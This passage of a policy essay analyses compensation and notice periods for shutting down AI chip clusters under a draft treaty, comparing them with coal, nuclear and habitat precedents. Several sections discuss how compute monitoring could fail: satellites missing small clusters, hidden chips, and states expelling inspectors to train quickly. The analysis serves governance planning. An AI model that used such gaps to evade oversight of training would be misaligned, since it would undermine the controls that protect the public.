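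Old chips may also suit some new work. Ornn looked at gpt-oss-120b, an AI model that anyone can download and that runs only a small part of its network for each word. At September rents and full use, an A100 could produce a million tokens (pieces of words) for $0.12, against $0.27 on an H100. The comparison combines tests with different software, and the A100 was slightly more expensive on an older model that runs its whole network each time. But it suggests that old chips can stay useful for tasks that don't need quick answers.

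None of this proves that the companies' book lives are right, and Rajgopal (2026) warns against that conclusion in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, which reconstructs Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing power to others and discloses more than its rivals about how many chips it has. He argues that people in the debate confuse three questions: whether companies spread their costs too slowly, whether they spend enough to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. An old chip that still runs is weak evidence on all three.

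Governments need better records than Rajgopal had. The draft AI agreement would already make countries register their clusters, and the register could easily include each chip's model, purchase date and use. Officials could then work out how much longer the chips will stay valuable without relying on estimates from the owners or their critics.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a chip can earn money for a long time and still lose most of its earning power early. Kshirsagar rightly emphasised that H100 rents fell by about three-quarters from their peak, though they later recovered some of the loss. For compensation, how fast rents fall often matters more than when profit reaches zero.

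Ornn's estimates of rents for longer contracts give some idea of that speed. They imply that in the fourth and fifth years from now an A100 will rent for 74% of its current monthly price, an H100 for 47% and a B200 for 31%. That is an average fall of about 7% a year for the A100, 17% for the H100 and 25% for the B200. The A100's rent has less room to fall. These figures are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them.

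When rent falls, profit falls by a larger percentage because running costs stay much the same. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, a 20% fall in rent cuts the profit by 30%. Profit also rises faster than rent during a shortage. At the same running cost, the 22% rise in H100 rents would have increased the profit by 35% in a month.

### What months of notice are worth

The formula for the share recovered during notice works for a chip cluster as it does for a power plant. Take a hypothetical cluster that earns $50 million a year after running costs and has four years left. The discount rate is 10%, higher than for the coal plant because chips are a riskier investment, and profit falls at a rate of 30% a year. The combined rate k is therefore 0.4, and one year's notice recovers

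(1 − e^(−0.4)) / (1 − e^(−1.6)) = 0.330 / 0.798 = 41%

(The formula treats the fall as continuous, so a rate of 30% leaves profit 26% lower after one year.)

The table compares this with a cluster whose profit holds steady and one whose profit grows 20% a year because of a shortage. The amounts in brackets are the cash that would fully compensate the owner on the day of the announcement.

| Notice | Profit falls 30% a year | Profit holds steady | Profit rises 20% a year |
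|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% ($100m) | 0% ($165m) | 0% ($246m) |
| 120 days | 15% ($84m) | 10% ($149m) | 7% ($229m) |
| One year | 41% ($59m) | 29% ($117m) | 21% ($193m) |
| 20 months | 61% ($39m) | 47% ($88m) | 37% ($155m) |
| Two years | 69% ($31m) | 55% ($74m) | 45% ($135m) |

If the cluster's profit falls over time, about 20 months' notice lets its owner recover the same share of its value as ten years' notice did for the owner of the coal plant with thirty years left. The 120 days' notice in the draft agreement would recover 15% of the cluster's value, compared with 3% for the coal plant. But a large cluster could train very powerful models in 20 months, so a delay that looks short compared with a coal phase-out might still seriously harm the public.

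If profit holds steady, one year's notice recovers only 29%, and the cash due rises from $59 million to $117 million. The owner would need about 27 months' notice to do as well as the coal plant's owner. A shortage therefore makes notice a worse substitute for cash when compensation is most expensive. Four years of growth at 20% is unlikely, but an owner who has just seen rents jump will probably ask the government to assume it.

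A cluster's remaining life affects its value less when profits are falling quickly. If profit falls at 30% a year, doubling the remaining life from four years to eight adds only 20% to the cluster's value, compared with 67% if profit is steady, because it would earn little in the later years. Officials who can show that profits were falling quickly therefore don't need to settle much of the dispute between Burry and Nvidia.

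### How a treaty could change the value of old chips

These calculations assume an ordinary market, which the draft agreement's limits on making and improving chips would change. Owners normally scrap working chips because better ones have come out. Without better ones, owners might run their chips until they break, which could take a very long time at Delta's failure rates. If the hypothetical cluster's profit held steady for eight years, the cluster would be worth $275 million instead of $100 million.

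The limits on training, however, would lower the chips' value, because owners of chips that had trained models would now compete for inference customers. Suppose rents fall from $3 an hour to $1.50 as a result. With a running cost of $1, profit falls by three-quarters, and the $100 million cluster is worth $25 million.

Rents would probably fall at first, because a training ban would cut demand for chips immediately, while a cap on production would reduce supply over several years. After that, rents would depend on how quickly demand for existing AI models grows. If it keeps growing as it did in 2026, owners who are still allowed to sell inference could gain more from the lack of new competitors than they lost on training. The government would then owe them no compensation.

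If inspectors switch off an owner's chips later, the treaty may already have made chips scarce, and the owner could claim a market value of $275 million. The treaty alone would account for $175 million of that. American courts ignore a fall in price before a planned taking, and by the same logic the government should not have to pay for a rise that its own treaty causes. It should pay what the chips would have earned without the agreement.

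Nobody can observe such prices once investors start to expect the agreement, so the government has to rely on prices from before the first serious public proposal. Germany could use a formula for LEAG's compensation that takes account of later electricity prices, because closing some lignite plants has only a small effect on those prices. A similar formula for chips would include every effect of the agreement on chip prices.

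### Fixing the date and choosing the method

The choice of pricing date can make compensation more expensive, as the Dutch government learned when it had to compensate coal plants at December 2021 prices. Chip rents can change just as suddenly. At the August 2026 rent of $2.69 an hour, an H100 that costs $1 an hour to run earns a profit of $1.69 an hour. If it always has a customer, has four years left and its profit falls at 30% a year, its remaining value is about $29,500, compared with $39,900 at September's rent. An owner of 100,000 such chips would gain about $1 billion if the valuation date moved from August to September.

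An average over the preceding twelve months would make that much harder to exploit. The law should also name the price index. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on one measure, while the median advertised price was $3.53 on another. The two measures cover different providers and periods, so the gap isn't just a discount. But if the law mentions only "the market rent", owners will cite the advertised price, which would add about $13,800 to the value of each chip. Completed rentals are the better basis because customers paid those prices.

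A government could avoid relying on rental markets by paying **book value**, as Alberta did for its coal plants, but the amount would depend on the useful life each company chose, even though auditors have checked the figures. If an H100 cost $30,000 three years ago, its book value is now $15,000 with a six-year life, $12,000 with a five-year life, and nothing with a three-year life. The government would therefore pay more for the same chip to the companies that Burry accuses of overstating their profits than to companies that had been cautious. None of these amounts is based on the $29,500 that the chip would still earn.

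**Resale price** is closer to what a court would probably want if the government took the chips. Rajgopal notes that used chips trade in a thin market, where prices swing with shortages and gluts, and that specialised equipment can be worth far more to its owner than to any buyer. Kshirsagar says that only companies with spare power, cooling and expertise can use second-hand chips, and that these are largely the companies selling them. Resale prices should work reasonably well for a university with a few standard servers, but less well for Google, which has a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, because nobody has ever tried to sell that much.

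**Rental income**, less running costs, comes closest to remaining value and is probably the best main method for large clusters. The estimate should account for time when chips are not rented. If the H100 above has a customer only 80% of the time and costs the same to run, its value drops from $29,500 to about $20,100. A valuation should use the average occupancy for that type of chip, because otherwise an owner could claim that every chip would have been rented continuously for four years.

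Long contracts are good evidence of future income, and CoreWeave could reasonably ask to be paid for its A100s at the contract price until 2029. The government should count only contracts signed before the cut-off date. Many of these companies also own shares in each other. Kshirsagar reports that Nvidia held about 7% of CoreWeave, which had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips. Companies with such ties could agree on a high rent at the government's expense.

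Meta uses its chips for its own business, such as choosing which adverts people see, so it has no rental income from them. Rajgopal thinks such chips should be valued by what they earn inside the company, but outsiders can't see that and managers' forecasts tend to be optimistic. The government could instead pay Meta what the same chips would have earned on the rental market. That is a fair guide to what Meta lost even if its own chips earned more, because before the agreement it could have rented other chips to do the same work.

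The valuation can be checked against the cost of replacing the chips. If new chips that do the same work as an old one cost $20,000, nobody who could buy them would pay $29,500 for the old one. A valuation above the replacement cost therefore needs an explanation, such as a waiting list for new chips. This check also has to use prices from before the agreement, because a cap on production could leave no new chips to compare with.

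### Buildings and power connections

A data centre's buildings last much longer than its chips. Amazon (2026) depreciates buildings over up to forty years and heavy equipment over ten to thirteen. Microsoft lengthened the book life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25 in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). At the end of 2025, Meta owned servers and network equipment that had cost $98.0 billion and buildings that had cost $55.6 billion.

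Notice does little for the owner of a building. Suppose a data-centre building earns $20 million a year after costs and would do so for another 25 years. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $184 million. With a year's notice, the owner recovers only 10% of that, compared with 41% for the chips whose profit was falling. If the building became useless after that year, the owner would need another $165 million in compensation.

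The building would very rarely become useless. A hall with cooling and a large power connection can house ordinary servers, and a factory might want the connection even if nobody wants the hall. If another tenant would bring in $12 million a year, the loss is $8 million a year and the compensation falls to $66 million. The government should pay for the difference in income between the two uses, plus the cost of conversion, not for the whole building. Halls designed for the newest chips may be harder to reuse, because those chips need far more power and cooling per rack than ordinary servers.

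Separate valuations can also lead to an owner being paid twice. When electricity is scarce, part of a chip's rent pays for the power connection, since a customer can't use the chip without it. If the government compensates an owner for the chips' full rental income and the owner then leases the connection to somebody else, the owner is paid twice for the same electricity. The government can avoid this by subtracting a market rent for space and power from the chips' income, even when the chip owner also owns the building.

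## Estimating what large clusters could do during a notice period

With 20 months' notice, the owner of the hypothetical cluster with falling profits would recover about 61% of its value. In the same time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as the largest known training run used. Both figures are simple to calculate, but it is hard to judge how dangerous a model those operations could produce.

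### From chips and days to FLOP

The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the number of operations the cluster performs each second. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. No cluster reaches its top speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit numbers and runs at half the 8-bit top speed, so each H100-equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

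At that speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The table gives the time for smaller clusters, the total FLOP each could reach during a notice period, and the day monitoring would begin under the draft's timetable.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in 120 days | FLOP in 20 months | Monitoring begins |
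|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 1.6 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10²³ | Year 2 |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat that run in 58 days, or twice during a 120-day notice period.

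Leading models may need much less than that. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, and one of 10,000 in 120 days. The owner of the smaller cluster would also need Anthropic's methods and data, which few companies have.

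Other runs are probably larger. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need almost six months for that, so it could not finish the model within 120 days' notice, but it could finish three such models in 20 months.

These totals are upper bounds. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", and companies use much of their computing power for experiments instead of final training runs. But a cluster running at half the assumed speed would still pass the limit in less than six hours.

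### Why the largest clusters come first

Under the draft's timetable, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would have until year 2, although the treaty text allows only 120 days for every cluster.

Large clusters are the most urgent because they can reach the training limit fastest. They are also the easiest to find, since they need large buildings and a lot of power. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A few sites hold most of the world's chips, so inspectors could cover most computing capacity within days.

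The inspection dates closely match the time each cluster needs to exceed the limit. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs almost 12 days, and inspectors would arrive by day 10. But a cluster of just under 10,000 H100-equivalents would also have until day 10, and could reach 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. That is more than eight times the limit and about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, but less than a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

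A slightly slower timetable would be much riskier. Scher and colleagues mention giving clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents ten days and those above 10,000 forty days. A cluster just below 100,000 could run unmonitored until day 40 and perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times as many as most of Anthropic's 2026 models used.

If the government closed clusters in this order, rather than just monitoring them, the owners with the most to lose would get the least notice. An owner of 100,000 H100s who had to switch them off on day 1 would lose the chips' entire remaining value, or about $3 billion at August 2026 rents. A university with 100 chips could keep using them for more than three months. The government would therefore need to pay cash mainly to the biggest companies, which voters may not like.

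### Old chips get cheaper but not safer

A chip that has lost most of its resale value still performs as many operations per second as it did when new. Lower prices also make forbidden training cheaper. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time, which would have cost more than $2.2 million at the peak rent of over $8 an hour and about $590,000 at the December 2025 rent of $2.10.

Better algorithms also let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one operation at the end of a 20-month notice period would accomplish as much as about six at the beginning. The hypothetical cluster would therefore become more dangerous to other people during that time, even as its annual profit fell by 39%.

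Small clusters would eventually become a problem too. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but if training became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as efficiency improves, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The draft would ban much of the research behind these improvements. It would also let the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change.

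Average rates can mislead because progress sometimes comes in jumps. According to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven. That is close to two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could mean that a closure date that had looked safe is too late.

The threefold figure may also be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though it labels the estimate speculative. If it is roughly right, Anthropic built better models a year later with no more computing power. OpenAI's models have become better at predicting unseen text, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds a remarkable acceleration over the past year. Larger training runs could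 explain some of that. If algorithms now improve twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the yearly factor is nine, and 20 months would multiply the value of an operation by 39 instead of six.

Small clusters may gain less than this because many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone with sixteen hidden chips would get little from such a technique, while the owner of a large cluster on notice would get nearly all of the benefit.

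### How much danger a month adds

An extra month of notice is more dangerous if companies can make more progress in it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, which faster growth in training compute did not explain.

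If that is right, 120 days of notice would give Anthropic as much progress as 240 days used to. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so the equivalent could be from 132 to 348 days. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

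AI models can speed up research without posing a high risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Companies' attempts to slow down offer another way to estimate how much difference a month makes. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in modelling by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress,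 the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The six-week pause gained so little time because Anthropic's other research continued. Its staff could keep improving their methods and then start the delayed run with better ones. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous model.

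Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland thinks that, if the company kept it up, this would delay the automation of AI research by two weeks and that of white-collar work by four. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei's approach to slowing down slightly while driving towards a cliff in fog, and writes, "You need to stop the car!" (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic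 is willing to pace the frontier*).

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate a much longer delay from limiting research directly. They calculate that restricting research on more capable AI to 15% of a company's computing power would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. They and Lifland belong to the same group, which wants a slowdown and expects very fast progress without one, so sceptics will discount the exact figures. But it is plausible that limiting research would cause a longer delay than limiting pretraining alone. A notice period that forbids only large pretraining runs would leave most of the danger in place, because experiments and AI-assisted research could go on.

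Shavell's test of harm against profit can also be applied to a month of notice. At August 2026 rents, a cluster of 100,000 H100s earns about $123 million a month after running costs, so each month of notice saves the government roughly that much in compensation. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 trillion of damage. The public does better by paying the owner to stop immediately if an extra month of operation adds more than a 1-in-81,000 chance of such a model.

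For all the world's AI chips, about 20 million H100-equivalents, the same calculation gives a break-even risk of 0.25% a month, or roughly 3% a year. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, without giving a date. Spread over twenty years, that is about 0.5% a year, below the break-even point. But extinction would do far more than $10 trillion in damage. At $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output, the break-even risk would fall to 0.3% a year, and payment would be the better choice.

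This crude calculation treats every month as equally dangerous, but the risk depends on how close developers are to a dangerous model, which nobody can reliably tell in advance. The harm can also outlast the notice period, because anyone with a copy of a model trained on the cluster can run it on other chips after the cluster closes.

### Does computing power measure danger?

Some researchers doubt that limits on computing power would stop the most dangerous models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. BackslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for most proposed agreements because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models.

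Nesov replies that this depends on how many operations the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that training a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the best methods of 2026, a hundred times the draft's limit. If methods become three times as efficient each year, that margin would last a little over four years. If they become nine times as efficient each year, it would last about two. The limit therefore still seems useful, but a government will have to revise it as methods improve.

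OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning.

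The draft's limits count operations in both stages, so a company could not avoid them by moving its effort to reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the lower limit for further training of existing models in 17 minutes, and a cluster of 1,000 would take 28 hours. During a notice period, improving an existing model may therefore be a bigger worry than training a new one.

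Computing power has also driven much of the progress so far. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the combined growth is fifteenfold, and it would fall to threefold if only training compute stopped growing. Algorithms might also improve more slowly if developers could not test them in large runs.

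People who expect slow AI progress can reasonably prefer a notice period to cash compensation. If METR's lowest estimate is right, AI has hardly sped up research, and a few extra months may add very little danger. In that case, the government would be spending billions of dollars on compensation to avoid a small risk. But the companies have the data that would settle this, and Davidson wants them to publish it.

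### The value of letting clusters run

A notice period also lets customers keep using the clusters. The break-even calculation counts only the owner's profit, though customers usually get more from a service than they pay for it. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI will bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and the fight against poverty. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also expects AI to be one of the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or misuse.

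This is a good argument against switching everything off, but a weaker one for leaving clusters unrestricted, since most of these benefits don't require training a larger model. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company moves computing power out of research and increases the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Customers could therefore get more inference during a slowdown than before.

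However, a company's own researchers use inference too. If AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, a cluster can add to the danger without training anything, by running a model that designs better algorithms. Amodei's waiting period is meant to let customers use a new model while keeping it out of research on its successors. To enforce a similar rule during a notice period, inspectors would have to know who is using a cluster and for what, as well as whether it is training or running a model.

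### Too little time to react

Other critics object that even monitored clusters are too dangerous, because a government could expel the inspectors and start training. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ FLOP before most officials had heard about the expulsion, and would probably match Grok 4's training compute before economic sanctions had much effect.

A large country could go faster by combining clusters. About 10% of the computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Ten percent of the world's AI chips is about 2 million H100-equivalents. If a government could run them as a single cluster, they would perform 10²⁷ operations in six days. Chips in different buildings can't work together that efficiently, so the computation would take longer, but perhaps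 still only weeks.

Scher and colleagues accept that this is a weakness of their plan. If governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country shut them down permanently.

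Destroying the chips would leave much more time to react, but most owners would suffer a total loss instead of a limited one. An H100 would still have earned $20,100 to $29,500 at August 2026 rents, so full compensation for the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $400 billion to $590 billion.

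## What owners and governments do before the deadline

The calculations so far assume that owners carry on as usual until the closure date and that the government then closes the asset. Either assumption could be wrong. Owners who expect a ban may rush to do what it will forbid, and a government that gives ten years' notice may change its mind during that time.

### The green paradox

In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy can raise emissions for a while, an effect he called the green paradox. If coal owners learn that the government will restrict coal in ten years, keeping it in the ground becomes less attractive, so they dig faster. The extra coal lowers the price, and power plants burn more of it.

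Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, begin with the simplest version of the theory, in which fuel costs nothing to extract and many owners compete. The price then has to rise at the rate of interest, because otherwise all the owners would want to sell today or all would want to wait. Annual sales start at

q = δηS

where S is the total stock, δ is the interest rate, and η is the percentage by which customers cut their consumption when the price rises by 1%. With Norman and Schlenker's values of 3% and 0.59, owners start by selling about 1.8% of the stock a year. If the government announces a complete ban in T years, nobody wants to be left with unsold fuel, and annual sales start at

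q = δηS / (1 − e^(−δηT))

With twenty years' notice, the figure is 5.9% of the stock, more than three times as much. Owners sell everything before the ban, so the ban saves no fuel.

No real market is this extreme. Mines have limited machinery, and the last tonnes cost more to dig than the first, so some coal would stay in the ground. Power plants, unlike mines, have no stock to sell off. A plant owner can't save today's unused capacity for next year, and one who already runs the plant at full output can't generate much more when a ban approaches.

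### Four years' warning for American coal

In November 1990 the United States adopted the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The cap applied to 263 of the dirtier generating units from January 1995, so mine owners had four years' warning that coal, especially high-sulphur coal, would become harder to sell. If Sinn's theory was right, coal should have become cheaper in those four years, and the plants should have burned more of it and chosen dirtier kinds.

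Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) checked this in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, using records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994 to compare plants that faced the 1995 cap with other plants in the same states. Coal on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price instead of a long-term contract price, was about 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, though the drop is less than 6% if 1988, when coal was unusually expensive, is left out. But the affected plants did not burn more coal than the others, and they bought cleaner coal.

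Long contracts explain much of this. They averaged about ten years, so most plants couldn't take advantage of a lower spot price. Plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market did respond, and bought roughly 14–17% more than the other affected plants. Regulators may also have contributed. In states where they had to pre-approve a plant's plans for meeting the cap, companies seem to have taken the cautious option of cutting the sulphur in their coal.

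Norman and Schlenker found a similar reaction in oil prices. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether Congress would pass the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. When the odds of passage rose, oil futures fell, and contracts for later delivery fell the most. Norman and Schlenker calculate that passage would have increased the world's oil consumption at the time by 2%. The bill failed, so their estimate was never tested. Oil futures also fell when a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered deeper emission cuts in the Urgenda case, which later hurried the Dutch government into closing Hemweg.

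Investors in new plants have the opposite incentive, because a plant needs decades to pay for itself. Nico Bauer of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues modelled both reactions together. In their models, investors start leaving coal power ten years before carbon pricing begins, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*. This lowers emissions by 5–20%, which outweighs the green paradox. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) estimates that climate policies reduced actual investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019.

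In China, however, developers proposed a record 161 gigawatts of new or revived coal plants in 2025 as a climate deadline approached, according to *'Rush' for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (Patel, 2026). The difference may be that investors have a reason not to build when they expect a deadline to close their plants, but a reason to build early when they expect it only to stop new projects.

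### Cutting down trees before the birds arrive

The clearest evidence of owners rushing to act before a deadline comes from American forests. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage the habitat of an endangered animal on their land and does not compensate them for lost income. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and leaving 200 acres of mature pine standing for one colony cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. But the owner could legally cut the trees until the birds arrived.

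*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examines 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina, surveyed in 1984 and 1990. It uses the number of woodpecker colonies nearby to measure how likely the birds were to move in. Owners had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand between the two surveys if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees up to 3.3 years younger.

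Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably changed their plans drastically while most did nothing. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years old instead of 80. They estimate that early cutting destroyed enough habitat for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies in six years.

Some owners moved much faster. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months. In 2006 federal officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, also in North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat. Residents responded by felling mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

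Other researchers found smaller effects or none. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that owners of habitat land developed it about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), a draft paper, found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. *The Cost of Species Protection* (Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2025) used much more data on land sales and building permits and found no effect on building activity, though it doesn't rule out large effects in a few tight land markets.

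The early cutting may also have faded because the government gave landowners with woodpeckers less to fear. In 1992 it drafted guidelines that halved the area an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it began promising owners who looked after the birds already on their land that it would not restrict them further.

Together, the studies suggest that owners rush to act before a rule takes effect when acting early is quick, legal and cheap, and when the rule would cost them a lot without compensation. Cash compensation weakens that motive, since an owner who will be paid the full value of the timber has no reason to cut it early. Notice without cash leaves the motive in place and gives the owner time to act on it.

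### Governments change their minds

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several governments put off closures they had already announced. The Dutch government withdrew its cap on coal plants. Germany brought five lignite units back from reserve in October 2022 and let its last three nuclear reactors run until 15 April 2023 instead of closing at the end of 2022. Uniper's Heyden coal plant returned to the market in August 2022, even though Uniper had won payment for closing it in Germany's first closure auction.

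Germany's delays were short, and it closed the reactors and lignite units within two years. Belgium abandoned its nuclear phase-out. A 2003 law required the Doel 1 reactor to close in February 2015, but parliament gave it ten more years (World Nuclear News, *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*). After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government let two newer reactors run for ten years past their 2025 closing date. In May 2025 parliament repealed the core of the law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions (Climate Change Laws of the World, *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*).

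Two parties had wanted to repeal the nuclear exit law for years but could not while the Greens were in government (The Brussels Times, *'A new energy era': Belgium officially overturns nuclear exit law*). By the time the law was repealed, five of the seven reactors had closed or were about to. The state is now negotiating to buy all seven, including those that no longer run, from their French owner, Engie. In October 2026 the prime minister, Bart De Wever, had draft laws ready to force a sale if the talks failed (The Brussels Times, *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants*, 2026). The two sides have since moved their target date to 12 December (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026). Belgium thought in 2003 that it could end nuclear power without compensating the owners, but it may now pay Engie to keep it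 going.

A government can obstruct closures that the owners want. In 2025 American power companies planned to stop burning coal at 23 units, after years of preparation. IEEFA's *Drumbeat of coal plant closures to continue in 2025* (2025) describes a federal effort to overrule the companies and calls it legally questionable.

Longer notice gives more opportunities for all of this. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government will cancel a closure, the chance of cancellation is about 8% over 20 months, 40% over ten years and 68% over the 22 years that Belgium gave its youngest reactor. Owners who expect a reversal can also make it more likely. They will keep the old plant in good condition and put off building a replacement, and the resulting shortage gives the government a reason to let the plant stay open.

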